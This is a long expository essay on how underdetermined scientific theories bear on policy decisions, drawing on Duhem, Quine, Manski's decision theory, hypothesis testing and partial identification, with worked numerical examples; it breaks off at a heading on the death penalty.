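# Underdetermined Scientific Theories as a Model of Uncertainty in Policy Decisions

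## What does it mean for evidence to leave rival theories standing?

In the philosophy of science, theories are underdetermined when the evidence is not enough to settle which of them to believe. This matters outside philosophy because regulators, doctors and governments often have to act while scientists still disagree, and the best action may depend on which theory is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* uses a shopping bill as its first example. Someone has spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. A friend who knows only this can rule out six oranges, which would have cost $12, but can't tell whether the person bought one orange and eight apples, two oranges and six apples, three and four, or four and two.

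How much this ignorance matters depends on what the friend wants to do. All four baskets hold an even number of apples, so the friend can promise to share the apples equally between two children without knowing which basket is the real one. Promising one orange each to three guests is riskier, because two of the four baskets hold fewer than three oranges.

Scientific evidence can also fit several rival theories. Suppose that children who play violent video games more often also behave more aggressively on the playground. The games may cause the aggression, aggressive children may seek out the games, or a third factor, such as bullying or neglect at home, may cause both. The correlation fits all three explanations, but a school that bans the games can expect calmer playgrounds only if the first is right.

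The book chapter *Underdetermination in Science* explains that rival theories have to conflict in substance, so that they cannot both be true. A forecast in Celsius and the same forecast in Fahrenheit are not rivals, because they differ only in notation.

### Failed predictions and competing theories

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and historian of science, gave the classic account of the problem in 1906. A hypothesis in physics predicts nothing by itself. To derive a prediction from it, a physicist has to add assumptions about the instruments, the surroundings and much else. If the prediction fails, the physicist can deduce only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false. Philosophers now call this holist underdetermination.

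*Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues* (Tulodziecki 2025) recounts the usual illustrations, which come from astronomy. In the early nineteenth century, Uranus was straying from the orbit that Newton's laws predicted. Astronomers kept the laws and gave up the assumption that they knew all the planets. Urbain Leverrier and John Couch Adams independently predicted another planet, and observers found Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit was also slightly off, and in 1859 Leverrier tried the same remedy, proposing a small planet, Vulcan, close to the sun. Nobody found it. This time Newton's theory was at fault, and Einstein's general relativity later accounted for the orbit without an extra planet. Duhem thought that scientists had to rely on "good sense" in such situations, but admitted that its judgments are not equally clear to everyone.

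The philosopher W. V. O. Quine took the idea much further in 1951. He pictured all human knowledge as a web that touches experience only at its edges. A person can keep any belief in the web by changing enough of the others, even if that means claiming to have hallucinated or revising the laws of logic. Larry Laudan objected that this describes what people are psychologically able to do, and that nobody has shown that doing so is always reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this reply incomplete, because on Quine's view the standards of reasonableness are themselves part of the web. Policy makers probably do not need to settle this dispute, because their difficulty arises as soon as the evidence leaves two or three reasonable responses.

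Contrastive underdetermination occurs when the same body of data supports more than one theory. Curve fitting is a simple mathematical example. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and each new point eliminates infinitely many of them but leaves infinitely many others. The curves *y* = *x* and *y* = *x* + *x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2) agree at *x* = 0, 1 and 2, but at *x* = 3 the first gives 3 and the second gives 9. If *x* is the dose of a drug and doctors have tried only the first three doses, they cannot tell from their data which curve to trust for the fourth.

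The two kinds merge if we count background assumptions as part of the theories, because a dispute over which assumption to drop then becomes a choice between complete packages of theory and assumptions. Early in the twentieth century, an astronomer could accept Newton's laws with Vulcan or general relativity without it. Tulodziecki treats these as rivals that the evidence did not distinguish until 1919, when Arthur Eddington observed during a solar eclipse that the sun bends starlight by the amount Einstein had predicted. Decision makers need complete packages anyway, because a hypothesis alone does not predict what will happen if they act.

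### Underdetermination now and for ever

Some rival theories seem permanently tied on the evidence. Newton realised that his mechanics makes the same predictions whether the universe as a whole is at rest or moving at a constant velocity, and Bas van Fraassen later made this a standard example of theories that no possible observation could separate. Philosophers have given such cases much attention because they seem to limit what science can ever establish.

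Other ties are transient, meaning that present evidence does not settle them but later evidence may. Jackson and Turnbull, in *Permissivism, Underdetermination, and Evidence*, report two examples. Paleobiologists disagree about whether the plates and spikes on the back of a stegosaurus regulated its temperature, defended it or helped members of the species recognise each other. Toxicologists have faced a similar uncertainty in experiments on whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer. Hardly anyone disputes that present evidence underdetermines some theories, though the claim that all possible evidence underdetermines every theory is contentious. The philosopher Philip Kitcher has called the milder predicament "familiar and unthreatening".

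Whether underdetermination is transient or permanent matters less to someone who must decide this year than to a philosopher of science. The useful notion for a decision-maker is practical underdetermination, which means that the evidence available now does not settle which theory is right, whether or not later evidence could. Lyre and Eynck (2001) proposed the term in *Curve It, Gauge It, or Leave It?*, a study of four versions of general relativity that make the same predictions. Turnbull (2018), in *Underdetermination in Science*, a survey article with the same title as the book chapter, distinguishes four forms of underdetermination, and the practical form is the one that working scientists meet and recognise. Usage varies. The bibliography PhilPapers, for example, uses "transient" only for ties that arise as new theories appear over the history of science, and lists the everyday kind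 separately.

Before scientists discovered the cholera bacterium, according to *Underdetermination in Science*, the data alone could not decide whether people caught the disease from one another, caught it by inhaling the vapours of decomposing matter, or inherited it. Such practical underdetermination can matter to a town council, which has reason to isolate the sick if the first theory is true, reason to clear away refuse if the second is true, and little reason to do either if the third is true.

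But a theory must do more than fit the data to be a serious rival. An elaborate enough story about a faked moon landing fits every photograph and rock sample, yet, as Tulodziecki insists, the evidence still decisively supports the landing.

### The cost of being wrong

When the evidence leaves serious rivals standing, anyone who accepts one of them may be wrong, and other people may be harmed as a result. Inductive risk is the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a scientific hypothesis, together with the harm that may follow. The philosopher Carl Hempel introduced the term in 1965. Heather Douglas revived it in 2000 with the case of dioxins, which the economist Manski (2026) also discusses in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*. If researchers run their animal tests in a way that produces too many false positives, dioxins will look more harmful than they are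 and the government will regulate them too strictly. Too many false negatives will lead to regulation that is too lax, and people will go on being exposed.

No test can eliminate both kinds of error with a limited number of animals, so somebody has to decide how much of one to tolerate to reduce the other. Hempel saw that rules for accepting hypotheses have no clear meaning until someone specifies how good or bad the possible results of accepting or rejecting them would be. There is a long-running debate about whether scientists should make these value judgements themselves.

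### Theories as states of nature

Decision theory, the study of how to choose reasonably under uncertainty, supplies a way of writing all this down. It imagines a planner, someone who chooses on behalf of a population, and divides the planner's problem into a few parts:

- The actions are the options open to the planner.
- A state of nature is one complete way the relevant facts could be, which together with the chosen action fixes the outcome.
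- The state space is the list of all states of nature that the planner treats as possible.
- The welfare function is a rule that gives a number, *w*(*c*, *s*), for how good the outcome of action *c* is in state *s*.

Manski often illustrates the problem with a choice between two ways of caring for patients at risk of an illness. Surveillance means watching them and treating the illness only if it appears. Aggressive treatment does more to prevent or soften the illness but has side effects. Imagine that doctors have so far treated every such patient aggressively. Their records show how patients fare under treatment, say an average of 65 on a health scale from 0 to 100, but there are no data on how the same patients would have fared without it. Two theories fit the records equally well. One is that the disease mostly stays dormant when doctors leave it alone, and the other is that it mostly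 progresses. The numbers below are invented.

| Action | Theory 1: mostly dormant | Theory 2: mostly progresses |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 90 | 50 |
| Aggressive treatment | 65 | 65 |

Surveillance is better by 25 points if the first theory is true, and treatment is better by 15 if the second is true. The planner wants the action that does best under the true theory but does not know which theory is true. Manski points out that maximising welfare is then logically impossible, and the planner can at most look for a reasonable way to choose.

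The table also shows inductive risk. If a planner accepts the first theory and orders surveillance, and the theory is wrong, the average patient loses 15 points. With the opposite mistake, the average patient loses 25. Records of another million treated patients would not help the planner choose between the theories, because both already agree about treated patients. Econometricians study problems of this kind under the name "partial identification".

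### Which disputes matter to policy

The table can be used to test whether a scientific dispute matters to a policy decision. If *w*(*c*, *s*) = *w*(*c*, *t*) for every available action *c*, the planner can treat theories *s* and *t* as a single state. Suppose that some believers in dormancy credit the immune system and others credit a poor blood supply to the diseased tissue, but both camps expect 90 under surveillance and 65 under treatment. The planner doesn't need to settle which explanation is right. The same is true of whether Newton's universe is at rest or in uniform motion, and presumably of the dispute about the stegosaurus's back.

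Agreement about the past does not by itself justify treating two theories as one. The two theories in the table match every record the doctors hold and still point to different actions. The same is true of the two dose curves if the choice includes the fourth dose. A planner choosing among only the first three doses could treat the curves as one.

As that example suggests, the test depends on which actions are available, and a new option can split what used to be a single state. A drug that strengthens the immune system would bring the dispute about dormancy back into the decision. The test also depends on what the welfare function counts. Hungry chimpanzees beg from a trainer who faces them but not from one who has turned away. They may understand that the trainer has to see them, or they may only have learned that trainers who face them are more likely to feed them. A zoo concerned only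 with feeding can ignore the difference, but one that gives weight to the animals' mental lives may not be able to.

For policy, the order of importance that philosophers have given to the kinds of underdetermination is nearly reversed. Rivals that no observation could ever separate will usually predict the same observable results for every policy, so the choice between them doesn't matter where welfare depends only on those results. (The judgement that no observation could separate them is provisional, since new instruments change what people can observe, as Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in 1991.) The choice still matters in the familiar and supposedly unthreatening kind, where the evidence has not yet separated the rivals. Dioxin researchers may well settle their question eventually, but the regulator has to set a limit before they do.

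### Choosing without accepting a theory

Much of the writing on inductive risk assumes that somebody must accept or reject a hypothesis before anyone can act. Richard Rudner wrote in 1953 that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of what a scientist does. Manski thinks the assumption is unnecessary. He proposes listing the credible theories in the state space, then choosing an action by considering how each option would turn out under each theory, without accepting any one of them.

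Accepting a single theory is then the special case of a state space with one member. A planner who lists only the dormancy theory can call surveillance optimal, since it scores 90 against 65. A planner who lists both theories can defend the choice only as reasonable, not optimal. Manski considers this a small loss, because a claim of optimality is fragile when it rests on an arbitrary choice of theory. The planner may still order surveillance, but doing so no longer implies a belief that the disease is dormant.

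The proposal still requires some acceptance. A planner who works from a list of theories accepts that the truth is somewhere on it, and leaving a theory off in effect rejects it, with whatever inductive risk that carries. The method also doesn't provide for unconceived alternatives, which are theories that fit the present evidence but that nobody has thought of yet. Manski acknowledges this limit, noting that decision theory starts from a planner who can list every state that might occur.

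## Why not act on the simplest or best-supported theory?

A planner who keeps several theories under consideration gives up the claim to have found the best action. Many philosophers and scientists think this is often unnecessary, because there can be good reasons to settle on one theory even when several fit the data. Some argue that one theory usually has better support than its rivals once we look at all the evidence. Others would choose the simplest theory, and medical researchers routinely use hypothesis tests to choose.

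### Looking for better support

In 1991, Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin published an influential argument against worrying about ties between theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argued in part that ties may not last, because scientists keep building new instruments and revising their background assumptions.

They also argued that evidence can support one theory better than another even when both have the same observable consequences. Suppose one theory says that the disease mostly stays dormant in untreated patients, and another says that it mostly progresses. Suppose also that the dormancy theory follows from a general theory about a family of diseases, and that doctors have often left patients with a related disease untreated and seen it stay dormant. The dormancy theory predicts nothing about the related disease, but those records support it indirectly,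 by supporting the general theory. The progression theory has no such indirect support. A planner who looked only at records of the disease in question would wrongly treat the two theories as equally well supported.

Some philosophers answer that a tie is a problem whenever it exists, even if the rival is different each time. John Earman objected in 1993 that nobody can judge how serious underdetermination is without saying which methods of inference scientists use, and that Laudan and Leplin had not done so. He also gave real examples from cosmology, where general relativity allows universes with different overall shapes that no observer could tell apart, even one who lived forever.

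The argument about support is the more useful of the two for a planner, because the records of the related disease are available now. Those records may rule out a rival theory, but often they will only weaken the case for it, and the planner will still need to know what would happen if it were true.

Most philosophers of science also refuse to give up a good theory merely because an equally good one might exist. "Give us a rival explanation," Philip Kitcher wrote in 1993, and then we can consider whether it is serious enough to threaten our confidence. This is a fair answer to someone who doubts every theory on principle, but it doesn't help a planner who already has two rival theories about the same disease.

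### Simplicity and other virtues

Occam's razor is the medieval principle that explanations should not posit more than they need. In 1997 the philosopher Richard Swinburne argued that, other things being equal, the simplest available hypothesis is the most likely to be true, and that we know this without learning it from experience. The economist Milton Friedman had made a weaker claim in a 1953 essay. He thought that science aims to predict what nobody has yet observed, and that the choice among hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well "must to some extent be arbitrary". Simplicity and fruitfulness could guide the choice, though he admitted that nobody could define either with complete objectivity. Artificial intelligence researchers also rely on the razor, and in 2024 Marcus Hutter and his co-authors called it the most important philosophical tool for science.

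Manski points out that Friedman never explained why a scientist has to choose one hypothesis when they could report what each one predicts. Manski also knows of no serious reason to believe that simple hypotheses are more often true. Elementary particles are simple in a way, but they combine into planets and mammals, and understanding the particles is not enough to understand the mammals.

People also disagree about what counts as simple. One doctor may call the dormancy theory simpler because it assumes no hidden decline in untreated patients. Another may call the progression theory simpler because it doesn't assume that an immune response or poor blood supply holds the disease back.

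Even people who agree about which theory is simpler can use the razor in two ways. If a lower mental faculty is enough to explain an animal's behaviour, a psychologist could either take no position on whether the animal also has a higher one or deny that it does. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that C. Lloyd Morgan, who formulated a famous rule for such cases, meant that the psychologist should deny it. A planner who takes no position on hidden decline still has to consider both theories. Ruling out hidden decline needs stronger grounds than the fact that the records make sense without it.

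Simplicity is one of several "theoretical virtues", along with explanatory power, scope, coherence with other theories and success in predicting new phenomena. Philosophers have mostly argued about whether the virtues make a theory more likely to be true or only more convenient. Tulodziecki thinks that even a settled answer would not resolve real disputes. The virtues can break a tie in the way philosophers usually imagine only if one theory has them and its rivals lack them. According to Tulodziecki, this doesn't happen in real science, where a controversy is serious because all the contenders have virtues. The particle and wave theories of light, for example, both explained refraction. Deciding between them took an experiment, which showed a bright spot at the centre of a round object's shadow, as the wave theory predicted.

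Tulodziecki may overstate the point. After decades of failed searches for Vulcan, keeping Newton's laws by adding an unseen planet looked much more contrived than general relativity, which needed no such planet. Tulodziecki does allow that virtues sometimes break ties. On what the book calls the Epistemic Labour View, a virtue counts in a theory's favour when it helps with something scientists are trying to achieve at the time, so researchers have to judge case by case. A planner needs a theory that predicts what will happen under each available action, and a theory of disease that unifies a lot of biology may be no better than its rival at predicting how untreated patients will fare.

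### What learning theory proves about simplicity

The mathematics of machine learning gives a more exact argument for simplicity. In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg (2023) considers programs that learn from examples how to sort new cases. For example, a program might have to decide whether each picture from a river camera shows a sea bass. The designer chooses a set of possible sorting rules, and the program picks the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on a sample of pictures that people have already labelled. This method works well only if a rule that does well on the sample also does well on new pictures.

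This depends on how flexible the set of rules is. If the set can match any labelling of the sample, even a random one, then it always contains a rule with a perfect score, and the designer learns nothing from the score. Mathematicians measure this flexibility by the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, which is the size of the largest group of cases that the rules in the set can label in every possible way. The central theorem of the field is that the program is guaranteed to probably come close to the best rule in the set if and only if the VC dimension is finite.

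The theorem also has a quantitative version. Let *d* be the VC dimension, *m* the number of labelled cases and *δ* the accepted chance of an unrepresentative sample. Then, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the gap between a rule's error rate on the sample and its error rate on new cases is at most a constant times

√((*d* − log *δ*) / *m*).

With *δ* at 5%, a designer who moves from a set with *d* = 10 to one with *d* = 100 needs about eight times as many labelled cases for the same guarantee. Without assuming that the world is simple, Sterkenburg concludes that anyone who wants such guarantees has a reason to keep the set of rules as simple as their knowledge of the subject allows.

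Often the designer knows too little to justify a small set of rules. Sterkenburg (2026) addresses this case in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, a sequel with the same main title. The designer arranges the rules in a series of sets, from least to most flexible, and the program adds a penalty for flexibility to each rule's error on the sample. The program then chooses a rule from a more flexible set only if it fits the sample considerably better.

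The philosopher John Norton would object that this helps only when the order of the sets matches the facts, and that appeals to simplicity stand in for particular background knowledge. Sterkenburg grants that the guarantee is stronger if the good rules come early, but argues that the designer has much to gain and little to lose. For a hundred nested sets with VC dimensions from 1 to 100, the formula implies that the penalty method lowers the bound on the program's error by more than 40% if the best rule lies in the twenty-fifth set, and raises it by only about 2% if it first appears in the hundredth.

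The preference for simplicity has recently come to look less compelling. Some very flexible neural networks predict well without any penalty, a puzzle that Sterkenburg leaves for later work. The Santa Fe Institute's *A sharp look into Ockham's razor* (2025) gives the example of AlphaFold, a complex AI model that predicts protein structures. That piece was prompted by Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues' *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (2025), which concludes that complex models are sometimes essential and that simple and complex models can complement each other.

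But even if we accept Sterkenburg's argument in full, it gives a planner no reason to bet on the dormancy theory. The argument is about the simplicity of sets of rules, not of single rules. (A set with few parameters need not be simple in this sense. The curves *y* = sin *αx* have only one adjustable number, *α*, but the set of them has infinite VC dimension.) A list of two theories is about as simple as a set can be while still leaving a choice. The argument may support keeping the list short, but it does not favour either theory over the other.

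The guarantee also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the sample. All the doctors' records come from treated patients, so the guarantee covers predictions about treated patients, but a planner who orders surveillance needs to know about untreated ones. The philosopher Kevin Kelly has objected more generally that people act on their beliefs, and that their actions can change the process that produced the data. Sterkenburg accepts this as a limit on what learning theory covers. The standard version of the theory also counts every mistake equally, so missing a sea bass is as bad as reporting one that isn't there, whereas for a planner one mistake can be far worse than another.

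### When is it costly to act on one theory?

Manski's main reply to defenders of the razor is that, as far as he knows, philosophers of science have never addressed whether choosing the simplest hypothesis leads to good decisions. Whether it does depends on what is at stake. Suppose everyone agrees that the dormancy theory is simpler, and a planner therefore orders surveillance for three diseases. The numbers are again invented average health scores, and disease B is the one from the original example.

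| Disease | If it mostly stays dormant | If it mostly progresses |
|---|---|---|
| A | surveillance 90, treatment 65 | surveillance 70, treatment 65 |
| B | surveillance 90, treatment 65 | surveillance 50, treatment 65 |
| C | surveillance 70, treatment 65 | surveillance 20, treatment 65 |

For disease A, acting on the simpler theory is harmless even if the theory is wrong, because surveillance is better under both theories.

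For disease B, surveillance gains 25 points if the simpler theory is true and loses 15 if it is false. Over many decisions like this one, surveillance would do better than treatment as long as the simpler theory was true more than 37.5% of the time, since 15/(25 + 15) = 0.375. Following the razor could therefore be the better policy here even if the simpler theory were false somewhat more often than it was true.

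For Disease C, however, surveillance gains 5 points if the simpler theory is true and loses 45 if it is false, so surveillance is justified only if the simpler theory is more than 90% likely to be true. Swinburne's principle, applied to two theories, implies only that the simpler one is more likely to be true than the other, which is not enough to justify surveillance even if the principle is correct. Similarly, the best-supported theory may have more evidence behind it than its rival and still be far from safe enough to act on.

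Choosing a theory first can also rule out sensible compromises. Suppose doctors can give patients with disease B a half dose, which scores 80 if the disease stays dormant and 62 if it progresses. The half dose is second best under both theories, so a planner who accepts one of them first will never order it. Yet it scores only 10 points below the best action if the disease stays dormant and 3 below if it progresses, while surveillance can score 15 below and full treatment 25 below.

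It also matters whether the planner would find out about a mistake. If the planner accepts the dormancy theory and it is false, the planner will see in the records that patients under surveillance are declining, and treatment may still work at that stage. But a planner who accepts the progression theory and treats everyone will never see how patients do without treatment, and could keep treating them unnecessarily for decades. Laudan and Leplin were right that ties between theories are often temporary, but whether this one ends depends partly on which theory the planner acts on.

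### Hypothesis tests as a way of choosing

Medicine has a more formal way to choose between hypotheses, the randomised trial, in which researchers assign patients by chance to the usual treatment or a new one. Because the trial produces data on both treatments, a large enough one could show which is better on average for patients like those in the trial. Real trials have limited numbers of patients, so researchers can reach the wrong conclusion by chance.

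Researchers comparing a new treatment with the usual one usually start from the null hypothesis that the two have the same average effect. If the results would be sufficiently surprising under that hypothesis, and the new treatment did better, they reject the hypothesis and recommend the new treatment. Otherwise doctors keep using the usual one. Statisticians warn that failing to reject a hypothesis is not the same as accepting it, but patients get the usual treatment in either case.

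A Type I error is rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true, which can lead doctors to adopt a treatment that is no better than the old one. A Type II error is failing to reject it when the new treatment is better, so patients miss out on the improvement. Researchers customarily set the probability of a Type I error at 5%. They then recruit enough patients to bring the probability of a Type II error to between 10% and 20% for an improvement of a size they specify in advance.

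In 2016 Manski and the econometrician Aleksey Tetenov raised three objections to choosing treatments in this way:

- The customary levels are arbitrary. Nothing in the theory of hypothesis testing explains why a doctor who cares about patients should tolerate two to four times as much risk of one error as of the other. If the treatments really have the same average effect, wrongly adopting the new one costs patients nothing on the outcome that the trial measured. The harm has to come from something else, such as the price or an unmeasured side effect.
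- The test ignores how much patients lose when an error occurs. Missing a 10-point improvement 20% of the time costs patients 2 points on average, while missing a 1-point improvement equally often costs 0.2. The error probability is the same in both cases. Manski prefers to judge a rule by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best action, which takes account of both the probability of an error and its size.
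- The standard theory compares only two treatments, and doctors often have more. Testing them in pairs may not produce a usable ranking. A trial can fail to separate A from B, and B from C, while finding that A is better than C.

Trialists have reasonable answers to the first objection. Doctors know the usual treatment from years of use, but a trial of a new one may be too short to reveal late or rare harms, so it makes sense to demand strong evidence before switching. A threshold that everyone knows in advance also prevents a manufacturer from choosing a convenient one after seeing the results. The psychologist Jacob Cohen, who helped make the 20% level customary, suggested that a Type I error is generally about four times as serious as a Type II error.

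Perhaps the best defence of the customary error rates is that many new treatments are no better than the old ones. If 100 of the new treatments in 1,000 trials are better and 900 are not, a 5% false-positive rate and a 20% false-negative rate would lead doctors to adopt about 80 of the better treatments and 45 of the others. If researchers swapped the two rates, which takes no extra patients in a simple one-sided test, doctors would adopt about 95 of the better treatments but 180 of the others. Under the customary rates, doctors therefore miss about 15 more of the better treatments but adopt about 135 fewer of the others.

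This trade-off is worthwhile if missing a good treatment does less than nine times as much harm as adopting a useless one. That may well be true of an expensive drug for a mild complaint. It is probably false of a cheap, safe treatment for a fatal disease, but the customary levels are the same for both.

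## How do data and assumptions narrow the theories to a set?

The planner in the medical example listed two theories. Patients under surveillance score 90 on average if one is true and 50 if the other is. Econometrics, the branch of economics that studies how to draw conclusions from data, has a procedure for deciding which values belong on such a list. The researcher starts with the data and very weak assumptions, finds every value of the unknown quantity that they allow, and then adds stronger assumptions to see which values each one rules out.

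### More data and different data

A pollster who asks 100 voters may happen to pick an unrepresentative group, and can reduce that risk by asking 10,000. But if one party's supporters refuse to talk to pollsters, asking more voters will leave the result just as distorted.

Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, used a thought experiment to separate sampling error from identification problems. Suppose a researcher knew the exact probability distribution of the observations, as if there were infinitely many of them. There would be no sampling error, so anything the researcher still could not work out would be an identification problem.

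Koopmans used the example of the market for a single good. Each period yields one price and one quantity sold, where the buyers' demand line crosses the sellers' supply line. Both lines shift from period to period for reasons that nobody observes, so an economist sees only a scatter of crossing points. The economist can choose any downward slope for demand and any upward slope for supply, draw lines with those slopes through every point, and attribute the differences between points to shifts in the lines. All such choices fit equally well, however many points there are. A government that wants to know how much a tax would reduce consumption needs the slope of demand, which it cannot get from these records.

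Data on something that affects supply but not demand can help. Suppose the good is a crop, and rainfall affects how much farmers supply but not how much buyers want at a given price. If prices are on average 2 lower in wet years and sales are 6 higher, then buyers purchase 3 more units each time the price falls by 1. This calculation assumes that rain doesn't shift demand, which is plausible for wheat but not for umbrellas, since people want more of them when it rains.

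Koopmans and Reiersol (1950), in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, gave a general definition of observational equivalence, under which two accounts of how the data came about are equivalent if they generate the same probability distribution for the observed variables. This equivalence covers only the variables that a particular researcher has, whereas Newton's universe at rest and his universe in uniform motion match on everything that anyone could observe. Koopmans and Reiersol also warned researchers not to adopt an assumption merely because it would single out one account. They wrote that "scientific honesty" requires assumptions to come from prior knowledge of the subject, and possibly from considerations of simplicity.

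### Settling for a range

For most of the twentieth century, economists treated identification as all or nothing. If their data and assumptions did not fix a quantity exactly, they looked for stronger assumptions. A few researchers reported ranges instead. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) traces this idea to Corrado Gini in 1921 and Ragnar Frisch in 1934, who both studied how to estimate the slope of a line from imperfect measurements. Random errors in *x* make the fitted line for predicting *y* too flat. Fitting a line to predict *x* from *y*, then rearranging the equation to give *y*, makes the slope too steep. The true slope lies between the two estimates.

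In 1954 the statisticians William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey proposed a worst-case calculation for surveys in which some people don't reply. Cochran later decided its figures were too large to be useful.

Systematic work began when Manski published bounds for missing data in 1989 and for treatment effects in 1990. The epidemiologist James Robins independently derived bounds on treatment effects in 1989. The mathematics is simple, so Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, asked why the work had taken so long to begin. He partly blamed social scientists' "historical fixation" on exact answers.

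Econometricians now call a quantity partially identified when unlimited data of a given kind, together with the maintained assumptions, would narrow it to a set of values rather than a single one. This set is called the identified set. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) describes a growing number of partial identification methods in econometrics, epidemiology and machine learning, though Manski still considers them mainstream only in econometrics.

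### Missing data

Suppose a health service wants to know what share of its patients have low scores on some test a year after treatment. It has scores for 80% of the patients, and 60% of those scores are low. By the law of total probability, the overall share is

P(low) = P(low | seen) × P(seen) + P(low | missing) × P(missing)

= 0.6 × 0.8 + *x* × 0.2

= 0.48 + 0.2*x*,

where *x* is the share of low scores among the missing patients. The health service has no data on *x*, but it is a proportion and so must lie between 0 and 1. If none of the missing patients would have scored low, the overall share is 0.48. If all of them would have, it is 0.68. The identified set is therefore the range from 0.48 to 0.68, or [0.48, 0.68] for short. Its width is 0.2, the share of patients with missing scores. Ten times as many patients would leave it just as wide if a fifth of the scores were still missing.

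Researchers often avoid the range by assuming that data are missing at random, meaning that whether a score is missing is independent of what the score is. Then *x* is 0.6, as it is among the patients with scores, and the overall share is exactly 0.60. The assumption is reasonable if a clerk lost a random fifth of the files, but doubtful if patients stopped coming because they had recovered or were too ill to travel. The health service can't check it against its records, because the records always allow *x* to be 0.6. Manski concludes that, without other knowledge, no data could persuade a researcher who holds this assumption to give it up.

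*Anatomy of the Selection Problem* (Manski 1988), the working version of Manski's 1989 article, contains a real example. Irving Piliavin and Michael Sosin interviewed a random sample of homeless people in Minneapolis in December 1985, including 106 men, and wanted to know how many would have a home six months later. They found only 64 of the men again, of whom 21 had homes. The share of the 106 men with homes was therefore between 21/106, or 20%, if all 42 missing men were still homeless, and 63/106, or 59%, if all 42 had found homes.

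Assuming the data were missing at random gives 21/64, or 33%. The true figure could easily be higher, if men who had found homes left the places where the interviewers looked, or lower, if having an address made those men easier to trace. Both ends of the range are also uncertain because the sample of 106 is small. Interviewing 100,000 men would remove nearly all of that sampling error, but if the same proportion could not be found again, the range would still be 39 points wide.

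To bound an average, the method needs some limit on what the missing values could be. If a fifth of the people in a survey don't report their incomes, the average income could be almost anything, because a few of them might be enormously rich. But a few rich people hardly affect the median, and Manski gives a formula for bounding it. With a fifth of the incomes missing, the median of the whole population must lie between the 37.5th and 62.5th percentiles of the reported incomes.

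### Treatments that patients did not receive

Comparing treatments is a missing-data problem too, because nobody sees how a patient who received A would have done with B. Suppose health outcomes run from 0 to 1. Doctors gave A to 60% of patients, whose average outcome was 0.5, and B to the other 40%, whose average was 0.7. Let *u* be the average that the B patients would have had with A, and *v* the average that the A patients would have had with B. Then

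average if everyone gets A = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4*u* = 0.30 + 0.4*u*,

average if everyone gets B = 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6*v* = 0.28 + 0.6*v*.

Since *u* and *v* can each be anything from 0 to 1, the average for A lies in [0.30, 0.70] and the average for B in [0.28, 0.88]. B's advantage over A could be as low as 0.28 − 0.70 = −0.42 or as high as 0.88 − 0.30 = 0.58.

This last range has a width of exactly one whatever the records contain, because the range for each treatment is as wide as the share of patients who did not receive it, and with two treatments those shares add up to one. Without data, the advantage could be anything from −1 to 1, so the records always cut the range exactly in half.

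The range also always includes zero, because any set of records is compatible with the theory that the choice of treatment makes no difference to any patient's outcome. The average outcome is 0.2 better with B, but if doctors tended to give B to healthier patients, that may explain the whole difference. Only a properly run randomised trial would justify concluding from the two averages alone that B is better by 0.2.

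Each state of nature is a pair (*u*, *v*) of the unknown numbers. Without further assumptions, the planner's state space contains every pair of numbers between 0 and 1. B is the better choice in any state where 0.28 + 0.6*v* is greater than 0.30 + 0.4*u*. The planner faces ambiguity, which means having a list of possible states but no probabilities for them. In *Credible Social Planning Under Uncertainty*, Manski (2023) says his work connecting identification to decisions in this way began in 2000.

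In the example of surveillance and aggressive treatment, doctors had treated every patient aggressively. Their records show an average of 65 under treatment, but the average under surveillance could be anywhere from 0 to 100. The records support the figures 90 and 50 no better than 70 or 20. A planner who lists only the dormancy and progression theories has already used other knowledge, perhaps about the biology of the disease, to rule out the rest.

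### What assumptions add

Researchers can choose from many assumptions that narrow the range without reducing it to a single value. Manski gives the example of three clinicians whose records, taken separately, put the survival rate of their patients in [0.4, 0.7], [0.2, 0.6] and [0.5, 1]. Suppose these are the rates at which patients would survive if they all received some treatment. If the rate is the same for the patients of all three clinicians, it must lie in all three ranges, and so between 0.5 and 0.6. The narrowest range, [0.4, 0.7], does not affect this result, because the other two already restrict the rate to between 0.5 and 0.6.

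The clinician is an instrumental variable here, as rainfall was in the crop market. An instrumental variable is related to which treatment people receive but is assumed to be unrelated to how they would respond to it. The assumption would fail if one clinician worked in a wealthy suburb and saw younger, fitter patients.

Assuming that the true survival rate is the same for all three clinicians would also conflict with assuming that outcomes are missing at random. If each range comes from the formula for treatments, the clinician with the range [0.4, 0.7] gave the treatment to 70% of patients, and 40% of all that clinician's patients received it and survived. The survival rate among those treated was therefore 4/7, or 57%. The same arithmetic gives 33% and 100% for the other two clinicians. If outcomes were missing at random, these would be the true rates, so the true rate would differ between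 clinicians.

Data can therefore refute some combinations of assumptions, even if no single assumption can be tested on its own. If a fourth clinician's range were [0.7, 0.9], no survival rate would fit all four ranges, and the researcher would have to give up at least one assumption, such as that the rates are equal or that the records are accurate. But the researcher couldn't tell from the ranges alone which assumption was wrong. Duhem described the same difficulty in physics.

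Readers can easily mistake an assumption for a finding. Suppose that B never leaves anyone worse off than A would have, an assumption that Manski thinks may be justified in comparing chemotherapy with a placebo. In the example with treatments A and B, this narrows the range for the advantage of B from [−0.42, 0.58] to [0, 0.58]. The new lower limit comes from the assumption that B is harmless, so it is not evidence from the records that B is harmless.

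In 2003 Manski named the general trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility, which holds that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. When a researcher adds an assumption to a list, the law follows almost from logic alone, because the longer list cannot be more likely to be true than the shorter one. The law is less helpful for comparing assumptions of different kinds, such as equal survival rates and data missing at random. Manski (2011), in *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*, accepts that credibility is subjective and that researchers who agree about the logic may still disagree about which assumptions to believe.

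### Does the death penalty reduce murder?

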